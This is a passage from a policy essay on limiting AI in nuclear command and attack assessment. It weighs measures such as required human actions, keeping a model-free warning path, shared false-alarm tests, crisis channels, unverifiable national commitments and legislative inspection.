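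**Required human actions** make the promise more specific. The usual example is the rule that two people must act together to carry out a launch order. A similar rule for attack assessment could require one officer to record a judgement from the radar data before seeing any model's conclusion, and another to identify evidence that did not come through the model. These steps would use some of the few minutes available, and officers could still perform them mechanically. However, a state can build some required actions into hardware. A switch that must be turned by hand is harder to bypass without being noticed than a software control, and a government could show the switch to visitors.

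**Separation of systems** probably offers the most safety while requiring the least trust. A state would keep at least one complete path from sensor to leader free of learned models, and would separate nuclear communications from the networks that conventional forces use. One model's mistake could then not affect all the evidence, whatever the rival did. But separation costs money and conflicts with the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces. Full separation would also take years, because some satellites already carry both nuclear and conventional traffic.

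**Shared test standards** would let states compare methods without exchanging software. They could agree on situations that any warning system must not mistake for an attack, starting with the rising moon, sunlight reflected from clouds and data from an exercise. Each state would run the tests in private. Old false alarms reveal little about present sensors, so sharing a limited number of them seems feasible. But officials might treat a pass as approval, even though a system that handles every known cause of false alarms may still fail on a new one. No set of tests can replace the thousands of years of evidence that the launch decision would require.

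**Risk-assessment frameworks** can help officials sort proposed uses before anyone builds them. Lin's six signs of a less risky use are a reasonable start because they separate maintenance from attack assessment without requiring secret information. States could publish their categories and argue about the borderline cases. A scoring system would be worse, because the probability bands in the Pentagon's existing risk guide are far too broad for an event that should be rarer than one in a million. A framework for nuclear uses would need some answers that rule out a use whatever its score, and those would amount to a prohibition.

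**Crisis channels** deal with the consequences of an error instead of its cause. Advance notice of missile launches can prevent some alarms, such as the one that a real Soviet missile set off in March 1980. A direct line would also let a government explain that a software fault had caused a strange movement of its forces. The line is less useful during an alarm, because there may be only minutes to talk and a government that had launched an attack would also claim that the warning was false. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel that could carry such messages, but it isn't clear that they have discussed nuclear command in either.

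These measures work better together. A separate warning path gives the officer evidence to check, a required action makes the officer check it, and a declaration lets other states know that both exist. A state could start on four of the six measures by itself, but shared test standards and crisis channels need another government's cooperation.

### What an unverifiable commitment can still do

Sceptics can point to earlier agreements that lacked verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but nobody could check this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Sceptics argue that a promise about software would likewise restrain only states that did not want to break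 it. They add that it could do harm if an honest government gave up a useful tool while its rival secretly kept one.

That argument is strongest for weapons that give a clear advantage to a state that cheats. It is much weaker for software that assesses attacks, because an unreliable tool endangers the state that installs it. Suppose that the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, as before, and that in one attack out of ten the country could retaliate only with the minutes an AI assessment saves. The tool would then prevent a failure to retaliate about once in 100,000 years.

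If a mistaken launch is at least as bad as a failure to retaliate, the tool is worth having only if it causes fewer than one mistaken launch in 100,000 years. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 years without a mistaken launch. If the yearly chance of attack were as high as 1 in 100, it would still take about 3,000 years. These figures are invented, but the calculation does not depend on what the rival installs. A state can therefore have good reason to keep the rule even if it expects the other side to cheat.

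Slower decisions might make an attack more likely if a rival believed it could strike before the government had time to respond. This is a real concern for a country whose forces are easy to destroy, but much less so for one with submarines at sea, which can deter an attacker even if the government responds slowly.

Unverifiable commitments can also affect decisions inside a government. An officer who doubts a proposed tool can cite the promise instead of arguing from scratch, and a supplier can know in advance that certain products will have no market. The American promise has outlasted the administration that made it, though with different wording. This is modest evidence, because the promise has not yet prevented anything an administration badly wanted. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly describes the UN resolution as a cautious step that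 rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

The sceptics' most serious warning is that a promise can be too easy to keep. If governments promise only that a human will make the final decision, they may feel free to automate everything before it and can truthfully report that they have kept their word. A leader would then decide alone, in a few minutes, using a warning, an assessment and a list of options all processed by software. A commitment that does not mention attack assessment could make this outcome look responsible.

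A legislature can check compliance itself by clearing a small group of its own inspectors to examine nuclear command systems, requiring a yearly report, and refusing to fund anything the rule forbids. This would not prove much to a rival, who has no reason to trust another country's auditors, but it would protect the country's population from its own system's mistakes, and it would not need another government's agreement. In the United States, Congress could do this by replacing the "should not" in section 1638 with a prohibition that includes attack assessment.
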